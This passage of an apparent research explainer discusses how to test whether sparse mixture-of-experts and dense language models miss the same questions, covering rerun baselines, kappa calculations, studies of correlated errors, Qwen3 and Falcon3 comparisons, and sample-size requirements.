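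One study, using its own measure of error similarity, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A comparison between a sparse and a dense model therefore needs a reference pair with similar accuracy. Otherwise, a low overlap between the sparse and dense models' mistakes might only mean that one of them is weaker.

### Why a model's own reruns are the baseline

A model's answers to the same prompt also vary between runs, even at temperature zero, and they vary more at the higher temperatures that many services use. Some of the differences between a sparse model's answers and a dense model's would therefore appear between two runs of the same model.

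Suppose model A from the example misses 200 questions each time it runs, and two of its runs share 130 misses. The runs then disagree about 140 questions, with a kappa of 0.56. Models A and B disagreed about 160, so rerunning model A would produce almost as much disagreement as switching to model B. If two runs of model A instead shared 190 misses, they would disagree about only 20 questions, with a kappa of 0.94. The 160 disagreements between A and B would then be strong evidence that the models fail differently.

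The baseline can be made exact. Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the chances that each model misses question $x$ in a given run. If runs are independent, two runs of model A both miss the question with probability $p_A(x)^2$, and one run of each model does so with probability $p_A(x)\,p_B(x)$. Averaging over all questions gives

$$\frac{\overline{p_A^2} + \overline{p_B^2}}{2} - \overline{p_A\,p_B} = \frac{1}{2}\,\overline{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

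The left side is the average overlap between each model's misses and those of its own rerun, minus the overlap between the two models' misses. It is zero only when the two models are equally likely to miss each question. If, on 1,000 questions, each model shares 130 misses with its own rerun and 120 with the other model, the difference is 10 in 1,000, or 0.01. The models' chances of missing a question then typically differ by about 14 percentage points. If each model shares 190 misses with its own rerun and still 120 with the other model, the typical difference is about 37 points.

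This calculation needs several runs of every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which each model answers every question five times and the researchers compare all 25 pairings of one model's runs with another's. Comparing runs of the same model with each other would give the baseline.

The experiment with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B described at the start, which changed the routing within one model, also gives a sense of scale. Its results for normal and modified routing work out to a kappa of about 0.72. That figure has no rerun baseline either, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to the modified routing.

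### How to test sparse and dense siblings

The training studies report losses and average scores, and Grover reports the accuracy of each run. None of these figures shows whether a sparse model and a matched dense one miss the same questions. The earlier comparisons within Alibaba's Qwen3 family don't show this either, because they measured how much answers vary between runs and how far two engines' probabilities differ.

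The Qwen3 family would still be a convenient place to start, because it contains sparse and dense models from the same developer. Models from one company tend to share mistakes, so a sparse model from one company and a dense model from another could disagree for reasons unrelated to routing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Having the same developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement.

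Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 siblings from the same developer, one an ordinary transformer and the other based on Mamba, a design that replaces attention. Before instruction tuning, the siblings' errors were more similar to each other (0.06 on the researchers' scale) than to those of models from other developers (0.01 to 0.04). After tuning, the Falcon3 transformer's errors were more similar to those of two other companies' transformers (0.16 and 0.17) than to its sibling's (0.11). Both Falcon3 models are dense, so this isn't evidence about routing, but it shows why a test should include models from before and after tuning.

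The sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, which is close to the size of the dense Qwen3-4B. Its total parameter count is close to that of the dense Qwen3-32B. Researchers could measure how much the sparse model's errors overlap with those of each dense model, then compare this with the overlap between dense Qwen3 models that have similar accuracies. They would have to run every model several times with the same engine and settings. The result would still be uncertain, because Alibaba may have trained the models differently in ways that affect their mistakes.

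For a cleaner test, researchers would train two dense and two sparse models on the same text, starting each from different random values. To separate the effect of routing from that of size, they would need one set of dense models that matches the sparse ones in active parameters and another that matches them in total parameters. They could save copies of each model throughout training and compare copies that have equal accuracy.

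If routing changes which questions a model gets wrong, a sparse and a dense model should share fewer misses than either two dense models or two sparse models do. If all three overlaps are about the same after correcting for variation between reruns, the sparse and dense models fail on much the same questions. The researchers should report factual questions and mathematics separately, since the results on memory and reasoning suggest any difference may depend on the task.

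The test also needs enough questions. For two models with 80% accuracy and a kappa of 0.5, the margin of error for kappa is about 0.07 with 1,000 questions. With the 198 questions in GPQA, the science benchmark used in the comparison of engines, it is about 0.16, which could easily hide a real difference between sparse and dense models.
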